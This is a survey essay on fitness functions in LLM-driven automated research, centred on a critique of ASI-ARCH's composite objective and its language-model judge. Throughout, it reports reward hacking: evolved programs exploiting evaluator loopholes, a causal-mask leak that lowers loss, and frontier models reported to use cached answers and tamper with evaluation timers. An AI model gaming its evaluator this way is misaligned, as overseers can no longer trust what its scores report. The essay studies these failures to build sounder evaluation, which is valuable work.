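# Combining performance and architectural quality in the fitness function of automated research

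## How automated search uses a fitness function

Automated research systems are computer programs that look for better designs, such as neural networks, scheduling programs or geometric constructions, with little human help. Such a system proposes many candidates, tests each one and bases its next proposals on those that did best. It decides which did best using a fitness function, a rule that gives each candidate a numerical score. The name comes from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that models its searches on natural selection.

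Most fitness functions measure only performance, such as accuracy on a set of test questions or the size of the object a program constructs. Some systems also score architectural quality, meaning properties of a design other than its measured performance, such as simplicity, efficiency, clean structure or novelty. "Architecture" here can mean the layout of a neural network or of an ordinary program. A fitness function that combines several measures by a fixed rule is called a composite objective, and each measure is a component.

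### One cycle of the search

Many current systems leave the proposing to a large language model. One of the best known is AlphaEvolve, built at Google DeepMind, which evolves computer programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems. They explain the method with a small one: find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles and no loops of four links. A search for such a network runs like this:

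1. A person supplies a simple program that outputs some network, and an evaluator, which is the piece of code that computes the fitness function.
2. The language model receives the text of the program and writes a changed version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program, counts the links in the network it outputs and subtracts a penalty for any triangle or four-link loop.
4. The new program goes into a database together with its score.
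5. The system draws one or more parents from the database, favouring high scorers, and the language model starts again from those.

*EvoMaestro* (2026) describes essentially this cycle as common to all existing systems of this kind. The cycle repeats without human intervention until time runs out or a program reaches a target score.

Selection usually involves some chance. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves programs for searching document collections, sometimes picks a parent uniformly at random, sometimes from an archive of the best programs, and sometimes with probability proportional to performance. Its fitness function is 0.8 times average recall (the share of relevant documents that appear in the first hundred results) plus 0.2 times average nDCG (a measure that is higher when the most relevant documents are at the top of the first ten results). The evaluator also times each program,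 and the language model receives the timings, but they don't affect the score.

A great deal depends on that single number. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each on mathematical problems and programming contests. It traced each winning program back through its parents to the starting program. The typical chain had six steps on the mathematical problems and four on the contests. Most of each run went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner.

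### The proxy and the true goal

Suppose a delivery company wants to send out fewer vans and still deliver everything on time. No evaluator can compute this true goal in a few seconds, so the engineers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. They save the orders from twenty past days and score each loading program by the average number of parcels it fits into a van. After several thousand candidates, the best program scores 40% above the company's own. But its output lists some parcels twice. The evaluator counts the lines in the loading list, so the duplicates raise the score even though the vans are no fuller than before.

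This is reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that does not serve the true goal. The AI company Anthropic defines it almost identically, as exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. The engineers could add a check for duplicates, but they would first have to know they need one, and people often discover what they wanted only after a search produces something else. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who used AlphaEvolve and spent many months finding the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions.

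*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as hackable if it ranks one option above another while the true goal ranks them the other way round. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. The definition is strict because a proxy is hackable if raising its score could ever make the true outcome worse, whether or not a given search would do so. If the robot may also choose its behaviour at random, with any odds, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all behaviours exactly as the true goal does and those that rank them all equally. Other unhackable proxies can exist when the robot is restricted to a finite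 list of behaviours.

So a flaw nearly always exists in principle, but its effect in practice depends on search pressure, which is how strongly the search selects for score. One measure of this pressure is how many candidates compete for each place the search keeps. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model it as a cut-off in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The selector cannot see the goal, so it keeps every state whose proxy value exceeds some threshold, and a higher threshold means more pressure.

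The law in their title comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone starts using it as a means of control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. Most people now know it as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the experiments that Skalse and colleagues review, the proxy and the true reward first rise together, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

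The words "tend to" in Goodhart's sentence matter because the law does not always hold. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* builds on mathematical work which found that whether it holds depends on how often extreme values occur in the goal and in the gap between goal and proxy. Roughly, if huge errors are much rarer than huge real gains, even strong selection on the proxy mostly finds real gains.

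### Three ways for a high score to mislead

Any finite test measures a candidate with some error, so selecting the top score also selects for lucky errors. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus random noise and call the resulting effect regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is only loosely related to ability, so the tallest recruits will tend to disappoint.

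Suppose sixteen candidates are equally good, and the test measures each with an independent random error of about five points. The best score will exceed their true quality by nearly nine points on average. With four candidates, the excess is about five points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses the multipliers behind these figures (1.77 and 1.03) in its model of systems that keep any change that scores better. In the paper's main experiment, small language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen items by 13 to 20 points when the loop selected on 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. On one task, classifying bank customers' queries, the 16-item loops showed a measured gain of 12.5 points, while accuracy on the unseen items ended about where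 it had started.

Those 600 items served as a held-out check, a test that the search has no access to, which catches this kind of error well. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on the organisers' private tests, two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, the private score fell by 1,610 rating points for a program that had improved on the public tests.

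Manheim and Garrabrant say that noise of this kind cannot be avoided, whereas *Embedded Agency* suggests it is the easiest version of Goodhart's law to overcome, because a statistician can shrink the estimate towards the average. Hu and Tang's results suggest that both are right. They removed the average bias from the reported gain by testing the first and last versions on 64 fresh items, though single estimates were still off by about six points. None of the stricter acceptance rules they tried led the loops to better instructions.

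A proxy may track the goal over the range of cases people have observed but not beyond it. In the van example, nobody packed a van more than 80% full on the twenty recorded days, and over that range fuller vans meant fewer vans. A new program packs them to 98%, so the driver has to unload half the cargo to reach the first parcel, and the round runs late. The program's score is accurate and not due to luck. Testing it on twenty more days of orders would confirm the score, because the program really does fit in that many parcels.

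Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the relationship between readings and storm damage changes at the top of the scale. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the same pattern in language model training. Early on, high proxy reward accompanies real quality, but strong optimisation then pushes outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data hardly covered. According to *Embedded Agency*, this is harder to anticipate than noise because behaviour can change sharply, with no sign of the change in ordinary cases.

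**Loopholes.** The evaluator may contain a mistake that lets a candidate score without doing the task, as with the double-counted parcels. The nearest of Manheim and Garrabrant's categories is adversarial Goodhart, which involves an agent with its own aims, but a search can exploit a mistake without such an agent. An edit that happens to exploit the mistake scores well and becomes a parent, and its descendants inherit the edit. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit evaluators that only approximated a condition, such as positivity, by checking a discrete version of it. Fresh test items help little if the same faulty evaluator grades them.

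A language model that writes the candidates can also work out how they are graded. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left active manipulation of the proxy out of its analysis because the models it studied were too weak to do it. This is no longer true of frontier models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites reports of them using cached answers and tampering with the evaluation's timer.

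### What performance tests leave out

For a neural network, architectural quality can mean few parameters, little computation per word processed, a layout without redundant parts, or a mechanism that differs from known designs. For a program, it can mean short, readable code, few hand-set constants, or a method that works for inputs of every size. A performance test misses most of these qualities because it measures a design's outputs. More generally, Wang and colleagues note that an evaluator compresses many properties into one score, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. *EvalSafetyGap* counts neglect of unmeasured quality as one form of reward hacking. This stretches the term, since a search can neglect quality without exploiting anything, but I think the broader usage is useful for a survey.

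Pelleriti and colleagues measured how programs change as their scores rise. Over a typical mathematical run, the best program grew to 1.33 times its starting length and 1.70 times its starting number of numerical constants. Contest programs, which began large, stayed about the same size. The most common edit was adjusting constants. They then took programs from the middle of runs and tuned only the constants, using a standard automatic method with 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best score of the whole run. A high score can therefore come from a new algorithm or from an old one with better constants, and the score alone does not show which.

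A search can somewhat favor simplicity even without a quality score. Georgiev and colleagues point out that many elegant mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, so a search through programs may favor them. This tendency disappears when the programs are themselves search procedures. The team usually ran AlphaEvolve this way when it wanted the best construction and did not care about interpretability, and the resulting programs were hard to interpret even when the objects they found were not.

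People add architectural quality to a fitness function for two reasons. They may want it for its own sake, since a smaller network needs less compute to run and a mathematician can learn from a readable program. Or they may hope that it exposes designs that gamed the performance test, assuming that such designs look wrong and will lose marks. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider both reasons in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. They warn that benchmark results are open to reward hacking, and their system, ASI-ARCH, includes a language model's grade for qualities that the benchmarks miss.

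A quality component included for its own sake only has to measure quality tolerably well, but one used to catch gaming also needs a suitable weight. In the cleaning robot example, rewarding the bedroom as well as the attic makes the proxy unhackable. But even a proxy that rewards every room can be hackable if its weights are wrong. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores 2 on the proxy, against 1 for cleaning the kitchen, although its true value is only 2.5, against 3 for the kitchen.

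Architectural quality and honest performance may also be correlated without one causing the other. Tidy code may tend to be correct because careful programmers produce both, in which case selecting for tidiness need not make programs more correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the parallel example of answer length. If informative answers happen to be long, selecting for length can yield longer answers that are no better. Similarly, the program that lists parcels twice might do so in one clean line, and the one that overfills the vans might be easy to read. Do designs that game the performance test tend to score worse on architectural quality, and do they still do so once the search selects for both performance and quality?

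## The three-part fitness function of ASI-ARCH

The ASI-ARCH team assumed that the answer to both questions is yes. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the team's paper, published in July 2025, says that relying on measured numbers alone "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and offers the language model's grade as the remedy. The paper by Xu, Liu and colleagues mentioned above is the revised version, with larger final tests and slightly different counts.

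ASI-ARCH designs the part of a language model that carries information from earlier words to later ones. In a standard transformer, the network behind most chatbots, this part compares each word with every earlier word, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a running memory of fixed size, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. The search starts from DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention that corrects its memory a little with each new word. A later human design, Gated DeltaNet, adds a gate that lets old contents fade.

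Three language-model agents run the cycle. A Researcher picks an existing design, proposes a change, explains the motivation and writes the code. An Engineer builds a small network of about 20 million parameters from that design, trains it on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and tests it. An Analyst compares the design with its parent and siblings and writes up the results for later rounds.

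### Two measurements and a grade

Each trained design receives this score:

fitness = ⅓ × [σ(loss gain) + σ(benchmark gain) + judge]

Loss measures how badly a network predicts the next token, so lower is better. The loss gain is the network's improvement in loss over DeltaNet, and the benchmark gain is its improvement over DeltaNet on standard tests of common sense, science and reading, with 500 questions from each test.

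The symbol σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The standard formula is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A design that exactly matches DeltaNet gets 0.5, a much better one gets nearly 1, and a much worse one nearly 0. Liu and colleagues use the sigmoid because linear-attention designs usually differ by small amounts, and the curve is steepest around zero, where those differences lie. They also use it because it flattens at both ends, which keeps one extreme result from dominating the sum. They count only differences within 10% of DeltaNet.

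The third component comes from a separate language model that grades the design from 1 to 10. According to the revised version, a grade of s becomes (s − 1)/9, so 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1. The grade does not pass through a sigmoid.

ASI-ARCH uses the total score to choose which designs to build on. It keeps the 50 highest-scoring designs in a pool, picks a parent at random from the top ten, and shows the Researcher four more designs from places 11 to 50 as examples. To encourage variety, the team let the first 200 designs accumulate before updating the pool, then updated it after every 50 new designs.

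### What one point from the judge is worth

DeltaNet, with a grade of 5, scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.444 = 1.444 before the division by three. Improving the loss can add at most 0.5 to this sum, and the same limit applies to the benchmarks. Raising the grade from 5 to 10 adds 0.556, which is more than any improvement in loss could add, even though the formula weights the three components equally.

One point from the judge adds 1/9, or about 0.111, to the sum. The standard sigmoid reaches 8/9 when its input is about 2.08. Beyond that, a sigmoid component can rise by less than 1/9, so a single judge point adds more than any further improvement on that measurement could.

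The real gain needed for this depends on the units. Suppose the input is the gain in per cent. Design A has a loss 2.1% below DeltaNet's and a grade of 7. Design B has a loss 5.9% below DeltaNet's and a grade of 6. Both do equally well on the benchmarks. The loss and grade terms add up to 0.891 + 0.667 = 1.558 for A and 0.997 + 0.556 = 1.553 for B, so A ranks higher. An improvement of 5.9% is realistic, since it is the largest among the 106 designs that the first version lists. By the same measure, Gated DeltaNet improves on DeltaNet by only 0.16%.

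A flatter curve would saturate later, but the measurements would count for less from the start. If the gain were entered as a fraction, with 10% as 0.1, going from 10% worse to 10% better would raise the output from 0.475 to 0.525, a difference of less than half a judge point.

Liu and colleagues observe that the average fitness of the top 50 designs rises quickly and then levels off. They describe this as intended, because the cap on each measurement discourages over-optimisation and so "prevents reward hacking". But each point from the judge adds the same amount up to the limit of 10. When the measured components flatten, the search gains relatively more from raising the judge's score.

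In the revised version, the team reports that fitness grows more slowly after about 900 designs while the judge's score keeps rising. They take this as a good sign, because they see the judge as steering the search towards principled and diverse designs once the easy numerical gains have run out. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) interpret the same search similarly in *ASI-Evolve*, the paper on the system's successor. They found that 78% of the high-performing designs from the second half of the search built on designs from before round 900, and see a shift from benchmark-driven exploration to "broader subjective refinement".

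A less flattering interpretation is that the search has shifted toward optimizing the component that is easiest to game. A network's loss is hard to game, but a language model may give a higher grade to a design that merely sounds principled. The 78% figure is equally consistent with this interpretation, since a search that refines old designs to raise the language model's grade would also build on early work.

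In the first version, the average loss and benchmark results of the top 50 kept improving after fitness had levelled off. This favours the team, because the improvement would be surprising if late rounds had served only to raise the judge's scores. It does not rule out a partial shift towards pleasing the judge, because the sigmoids never become completely flat, so some pressure on performance remains. The two versions also describe the judge's curve differently. According to a caption in the first version, the judge and benchmark components level off together, and only the loss component climbs throughout.

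Xu and colleagues also defend the sigmoid by arguing that it gives high scorers fairly equal chances of becoming parents, so benchmark leaders cannot take over. I don't think this defence works for the system's selection rule, which already picks at random among the top ten, however far apart their scores are. A sigmoid applied to a single measurement never changes the order of the candidates. It changes who enters the top ten only because the fitness function adds other components to it, including the judge's score.

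### What the judge grades

Liu and colleagues give two different lists of the judge's criteria. One list has innovation, structural complexity, correct implementation and how the loss falls during training. The other has complexity, computational efficiency, novelty and measured performance.

So in the first version, performance enters the sum twice, once through the sigmoids and again through the judge. This weakens the judge as a defence against gaming. If a design gets an undeservedly high benchmark score, the judge is given that score along with the code and may raise its grade as well. To catch the problem, it would have to find something in the code that outweighs the good score.

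The scale is fixed at two points, with DeltaNet at 5, which the team calls the midpoint, and Gated DeltaNet at 10. At the model size used in the search, these designs are almost impossible to tell apart by performance. Their losses are 4.5749 and 4.5678, and their mean scores on the seven tests that the first version averages are 36.23% and 36.60%. Random guessing would score about 36.9%, because several of the tests offer only two answers. With 500 questions per test, the sampling error of the average is about 0.8 points, roughly twice the gap between the two designs.

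Yet the five judge points between DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet add 0.556 to Gated DeltaNet's sum. If the sigmoids again take gains in per cent, its loss adds 0.04 and its benchmarks add 0.24. Two thirds of its advantage over DeltaNet would then come from where the team placed it on the judge's scale.

The anchors could be defended as expressing the quality of an idea, which a tiny network may not reveal, and that is a fair reason to have a judge. But the larger tests don't clearly support the ordering either. In the first version, with 340 million parameters and 15 billion training tokens, Gated DeltaNet averages 47.32% and DeltaNet 46.54%. In the results for 1.3 billion parameters, which Xu and colleagues also print, Gated DeltaNet averages 50.46% and DeltaNet 51.04%. Most of the difference in each case comes from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, where Gated DeltaNet leads by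 7.9 points at the smaller size and trails by 6.6 at the larger.

Using an existing design as the top of the scale causes another problem. A candidate that the judge considers far better than Gated DeltaNet can still get only a 10, so the grade cannot distinguish between the best candidates. Meanwhile, the judge has four points for separating designs that are worse than DeltaNet, though such designs are of little use to the search.

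Novelty is a doubtful criterion here too. Liu and colleagues had a language model trace the ideas in each design to published papers, to the system's own earlier experiments or to neither. It labelled 6.6% of the ideas in the 106 best designs as original, against 10.4% in the rest. The best designs mostly recombined familiar parts such as gates and convolutions (filters that mix neighbouring words). A judge may well count a new combination as novel, however, so its novelty scores may differ from this measure of originality.

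Little is public about how reliable the grades are. The paper's appendix includes the instructions for the agents that plan, check, debug and analyse designs, but not those for the judge. Liu and colleagues say they gave the judge detailed guidelines for consistency and slightly raised its temperature to get fuller justifications. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random, which would normally make grades less repeatable.

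The only outside criticism at hand is *A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, a post that the forum LessWrong rejected under its rules on AI-written content. The post carries little authority, but one of its objections can easily be assessed on its merits. If an eloquent explanation can raise the grade, the search may learn to write better explanations. The ASI-ARCH paper doesn't compare judges, so it doesn't show how much this matters. The worry is more concrete because the Researcher is instructed to write "revolutionary" code and a case that the design has "breakthrough potential", which would be close to a sales pitch if the judge reads it.

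### The checks outside the sum

ASI-ARCH also relies on pass-or-fail checks, and a high grade cannot make up for failing one. Most of them concern a well-known way to cheat at language modelling. A network is supposed to predict each word from the words before it, so a mask hides the later words during training. If the code applies the mask wrongly, the network has access to the word it should predict, and its loss drops sharply even though the design is no better.

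Before training, a checking agent reads the code to verify that the masks work and that computation does not grow with the square of the text's length, and it repairs faults where it can. Another check finds the five most similar motivations in the archive, and a language model decides whether the proposal is new. During training, the system stops runs that have an abnormally low loss or take far longer than their peers, for example two or three times as long. The agent then has to revise the code.

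After training, the system discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, which at this size means below about 4.12. This crude threshold would miss a leak that lowered the loss by 5%, and the design would earn a high score because Gated DeltaNet's legitimate improvement is thirty times smaller. The revised version therefore adds a causality check, which tests whether information from later words reaches earlier predictions. A common way to test this is to change a later word and see whether any earlier output changes.

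These checks don't require a judgment about elegance, and they target the one form of gaming that the team describes in detail. Neither version includes a case where the judge caught a cheating design that the checks had missed. The claim that the grade prevents reward hacking is therefore less well supported than the claim that the checks do.

To advance from the first stage to training at a larger size, a design has to beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. The judge's grade is not a criterion, so a design with a 10 and a poor loss does not advance. The grade does influence which designs become parents, and so what the search explores.

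### What the search produced

Both versions report 1,773 experiments, of which 1,350 passed this first filter. According to the first version, the team then removed designs with too many parameters or too much complexity, and trained about 400 of the rest at roughly 340 million parameters on a billion tokens. They kept 106 of these, or 105 according to the revised version. Each of the two stages took about 10,000 GPU hours, according to the first version.

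Gains at 20 million parameters were often a poor guide to gains at 340 million. FusionFeedback-MixNormNet, the design with the lowest loss at 20 million, had a loss 5.9% lower than DeltaNet's at that size but 1.7% lower at 340 million. OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter had the best benchmark average at 340 million, though it was less than a point ahead of DeltaNet at 20 million. The table lists SpectralContextMixer's loss at 20 million as 5.1512, which is much worse than DeltaNet's, but marks the difference as an improvement. The number may be a misprint, since a design with that loss should have failed the first filter.

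The team chose five designs for the final tests. The scores below are percentage-point differences from DeltaNet's average.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Designs kept after the second stage | 106 | 105 |
| Size of the final networks | 340 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Best of the five finalists | +1.97 (PathGateFusionNet) | +0.97 (FusionGatedFIRNet) |
| Mamba2, a human design | +1.30 | +0.34 |
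| Gated DeltaNet | +0.78 | −0.58 |

The best finalist leads Mamba2 by a similar margin in both versions, 0.67 and 0.63 points. The lead over DeltaNet halves, and a different design comes first. For the larger test, the revised version reports training the 1.3-billion-parameter networks on 15 billion tokens, while Xu and colleagues report 100 billion.

The larger test includes a partial held-out check because it adds six new benchmarks to those that guided the search, which the team calls development benchmarks. In the revised version, the five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the development benchmarks and 0.29 on the new ones. Of the five, AdaMultiPathGateNet scores just below DeltaNet on the development benchmarks, as does PathGateFusionNet on the new ones.

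The drop from 0.77 to 0.29 may come from new tests that suit DeltaNet rather than from overfitting, since Mamba2 shows a similar drop even though this search had no part in designing it. Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet goes from 0.71 points on the development benchmarks to −0.13 on the new ones. Most of the finalists hold up better on the new benchmarks than Mamba2 does, which is decent evidence that the search found real improvements. The team also reports in the revised version that the designs transferred to three other model families. These results don't show how much the judge contributed, since a search on loss and benchmarks alone might have found equally good designs.

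Efficiency was among the judge's criteria, but the five finalists use more memory and train more slowly than the human designs. In the revised version, their peak memory at 1.3 billion parameters is 16 to 23 GB, against about 11.5 GB for the human designs. Extra paths tend to need more memory, and all five finalists run several side by side, such as short filters, long filters and DeltaNet's own memory, and learn how to mix them.

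This comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the judge, which graded networks of 20 million parameters and had no measurements of memory use at 65 times that size. Fast linear attention also depends on custom code for graphics processors, and in the first version the team says it wrote none for the new designs. Better code might narrow the gap. Xu and colleagues concede that the judge's penalty for computationally demanding designs cannot guarantee that the new designs will run as fast as the best human ones. But peak memory and training time are easy to measure, even on a small network, and the fitness function includes neither. Efficiency was only one consideration in the judge's single grade, so novelty could make up for poor efficiency.

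The team does address a related worry, that the search might succeed simply by building larger networks. In the first version, most designs have between 400 and 600 million parameters throughout the search, with no upward trend. These counts apparently refer to the designs at their larger size, where the DeltaNet baseline has about 340 million. If so, most designs were larger than the baseline from early on. The later filter for excessive size would have removed some of them.

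### The judge in ASI-Evolve

Neither version of the ASI-ARCH paper includes a search without the judge. Liu and colleagues say testing the system's parts separately would have cost too much. The revised version reports two reruns, both with the judge. Their best totals differ by 0.085, which is less than one judge point.

ASI-Evolve, published in March 2026, generalises the system to other research problems and makes the judge optional. Xu and colleagues recommend using the judge for qualities that fixed rules capture poorly. Their account of architecture design covers the same 1,773 rounds and describes the same composite objective, which combines sigmoid-transformed measurements with a grade for complexity, efficiency and innovation.

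The researchers also searched for reinforcement learning algorithms, which train language models by rewarding good answers. For this search, they dropped the sigmoids and used a weighted sum of benchmark accuracy and the judge's grade to focus on "raw performance gains and algorithmic coherence". Without the sigmoids, a large measured gain keeps its full value, so the judge does not gain influence as performance improves. Over 300 rounds, the search found ten algorithms that beat a standard method, GRPO, on a model with 4 billion parameters. Three of them showed statistically significant improvements in every tested domain on a model with 14 billion parameters. The two searches differ in too many other ways to show whether the simpler formula helped.

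The best evidence for using a language model's grade comes from a third problem, in which the system wrote rules for cleaning training text. In each round it applied a set of rules to 500 documents, and a language model compared 50 of the cleaned documents with the originals and graded the results from 1 to 10. The system trained no networks during this search, so it had to rely on the grades. Xu and colleagues then trained 3-billion-parameter networks on the original and the cleaned text. The cleaned text raised the average score over 18 benchmarks from 40.17% to 44.13%, although a few scores fell, including the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

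So optimising a language model's grade can produce gains on a separate measure. But this case was probably easier to judge, because leftover web code and broken sentences are visible on the page, and the judge could compare each document before and after cleaning. To grade a new attention mechanism, the judge has to predict from the code how a network will behave, often at a size nobody has yet trained.

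Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of removing individual components, which the earlier work had not done, but they used a problem where a judge's score would add little. The system had to fit 26 circles into a square and maximise the sum of their radii. They removed either the agent that analyses results or the library of prior knowledge, and ran each variant three times. The search stalled for long periods without the analysis agent, while removing the library only slowed its start.

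Repeating the ASI-ARCH search without its judge would take about another 10,000 hours of computing for the first stage alone. A test that needs less computing would be to rank the existing 1,773 designs again without the judge's grade and count how many of the top ten change. This would show how often the grade decided which designs became parents, but not which designs a search without the judge would have produced.

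## What the weights in a weighted sum mean

ASI-ARCH gives its three components equal weights, yet a single point from its judge can count for more than a large improvement in loss. Something similar can happen in any weighted sum. A weight determines how much of one criterion offsets a unit of another.

Suppose a fitness function adds a design's accuracy, in percentage points, to twice its quality grade, which runs from 1 to 10. One grade point then counts as much as two points of accuracy, so a design with 76% accuracy and a grade of 7 ties with one that has 80% accuracy and a grade of 5. RankEvolve weights recall at 0.8 and nDCG at 0.2, so one point of recall counts as much as four points of nDCG.

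The rate depends on the units as well as the weights. If someone enters accuracy as a fraction, so that 80% becomes 0.8, without changing the weights, one grade point counts as much as 200 percentage points of accuracy. The search would then use accuracy only to break ties. When setting a weight, it is therefore better to ask "How much accuracy would you give up to raise the grade from 5 to 6?" than "How important is quality?" People may answer differently for a step from 9 to 10, or for a design that is already 99% accurate, but a weighted sum applies the same rate everywhere.

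### Why equal weights are not neutral

If every candidate has the same accuracy, accuracy doesn't affect the ranking, whatever its weight. More generally, a component's effective weight is roughly its stated weight multiplied by its spread among the candidates.

Suppose a search scores each candidate by the equally weighted sum of its accuracy, expressed as a fraction, and a judge's grade from 1 to 10, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the standard deviation across candidates is one percentage point for accuracy and one point for the grade, these become 0.01 and 0.11 on the common scale. If accuracy and grade vary independently, the grade then accounts for 99% of the variance in the total, and ranking candidates by the total gives almost the same order as ranking them by grade alone.

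Effective weights also change as the search proceeds. Early on, when accuracies are spread evenly from 50% to 80%, accuracy has nearly as much influence in this example as the grade. Once selection has removed the less accurate designs and the rest all have accuracies between 79% and 80%, the same formula ranks them almost entirely by grade.

A common remedy is to rescale each component to fit the current candidates. Min-max scaling gives the worst candidate on each criterion a 0 and the best a 1, and places the rest in proportion. This equalises the ranges, but it makes the exchange rate depend on which other candidates are in the pool. Suppose design A has an accuracy of 80 and a grade of 5, while B has 78 and 7. Adding a third design can put either of them ahead:

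| Third design (accuracy, grade) | Accuracy points that one grade point buys | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 5) | 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| (77, 10) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

If the pool also contains (70, 5), accuracy ranges from 70 to 80 and the grade from 5 to 7, so B's two extra grade points easily outweigh its two missing points of accuracy. If it contains (77, 10) instead, accuracy ranges only from 77 to 80 and the grade from 5 to 10, so the extra grade points no longer outweigh the missing accuracy, even though A and B are unchanged.

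In an evolutionary search, the pool changes constantly. One broken candidate with 10% accuracy would squeeze the others together at the top of the accuracy scale, so their ranking would depend mainly on the grade. Dividing by the standard deviation is less sensitive to a single outlier, but the exchange rate still depends on the pool. Fixing both ends of each scale in advance prevents these reversals, but it also sets an exchange rate, so the designer might as well choose that rate deliberately.

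### Balanced designs that no weights select

A candidate is on the Pareto front if no other candidate is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose the front consists of three designs, whose scores for performance and quality are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With a weight of w on performance and 1 − w on quality, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced design never has the highest total. If the balanced design scored (0.6, 0.6) instead, it would have the highest total for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

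On a plot of the two criteria, all points with the same total lie on a straight line, and the exchange rate sets its slope. The candidate with the highest total is the last one this line touches as it slides outwards. Some choice of weights can select a candidate on a bulge in the front, but none can select one in a dent, because changing the weights only tilts the line. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) is the standard reference for this problem.

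Even when the front has no dents, evenly spaced weights can produce designs that cluster at the extremes. This happens where the front is nearly straight, because a tiny change in the weights moves the best-scoring design from one end to the other. *SURF* (2026) proposes a way to adjust the weight so that the solutions spread evenly along the front.

If researchers really value a unit of performance at a fixed amount of quality, the balanced design (0.4, 0.4) is worse, and missing it is no loss. The weighted sum is the wrong objective if they would rather have some of both than all of one, because their exchange rate between performance and quality then varies along the front.

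### Grades without a unit

Each percentage point of accuracy represents the same number of additional correct answers. Grades are ordinal, so they rank designs without measuring how far apart they are. Suppose a judge grades designs as acceptable, good or excellent, and the fitness function codes these grades as 1, 2 and 3 and adds the gain in accuracy in percentage points. A good design with a gain of 1.5 then scores 3.5, while an excellent design with no gain scores 3. If excellent is coded as 5 instead, the excellent design scores higher. Both codings preserve the judge's order, and the grades provide no basis for choosing between them.

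*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for criteria such as interpretability, because averaging scores only makes sense if the distances between them are meaningful. Asking a language model judge for a number doesn't solve it, since the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same improvement as the step from 9 to 10. A designer could instead ask researchers how much accuracy each step is worth and replace the grades with their answers. This takes more work, but it expresses the grade in units of accuracy.

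### Ranking by each criterion

Another way to avoid units is to rank the candidates on each criterion and combine the ranks. *Navigating the Alpha Jungle* (Shi, Duan and Li, 2025) does this in a search for alphas, which are formulas that predict stock returns. A language model writes and refines the formulas, and the system tests them on past prices and scores each one on five criteria: predictive power, the stability of that power over time, turnover (frequent trading is expensive), difference from the formulas already found, and the risk of overfitting.

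The first four scores are percentile ranks, each the share of formulas in a growing repository that do not beat the new one. A language model grades the fifth, overfitting risk, and the total is the plain average of all five. Shi and colleagues prefer ranks to fixed thresholds, which might be too strict early in the search and too lenient later.

One formula in their worked example scores 0.4 out of 10 for stability and 0.3 for predictive power, which means that about 97% of the stored formulas predict better. Its total is still 4.89, because it scores 10 for turnover, 8 for overfitting risk and 5.75 for difference. The search refined this formula next, partly because it had explored it so little, and the new version scored 7.1 for predictive power and 6.88 overall. Giving a weak formula a high total can therefore help the search if the formula leads to a better one. Both versions scored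 10 for turnover, so turnover did not affect their comparison.

Shi and colleagues also tested different sets of criteria, always with equal weights, on prices from 2021 to 2024 that the search had not used. With one of their two forecasting models, searching on predictive power alone led to a yearly return 9.4 points above the market. Adding difference raised this to 10.0, and then adding turnover raised it to 10.6. Stability lowered it to 10.3, and the language model's grade raised it to 10.8. With the other forecasting model, the first three criteria led to a return 11.9 points above the market, slightly better than the 11.7 with all five. The extra criteria therefore helped, but the benefit came mostly from difference and turnover.

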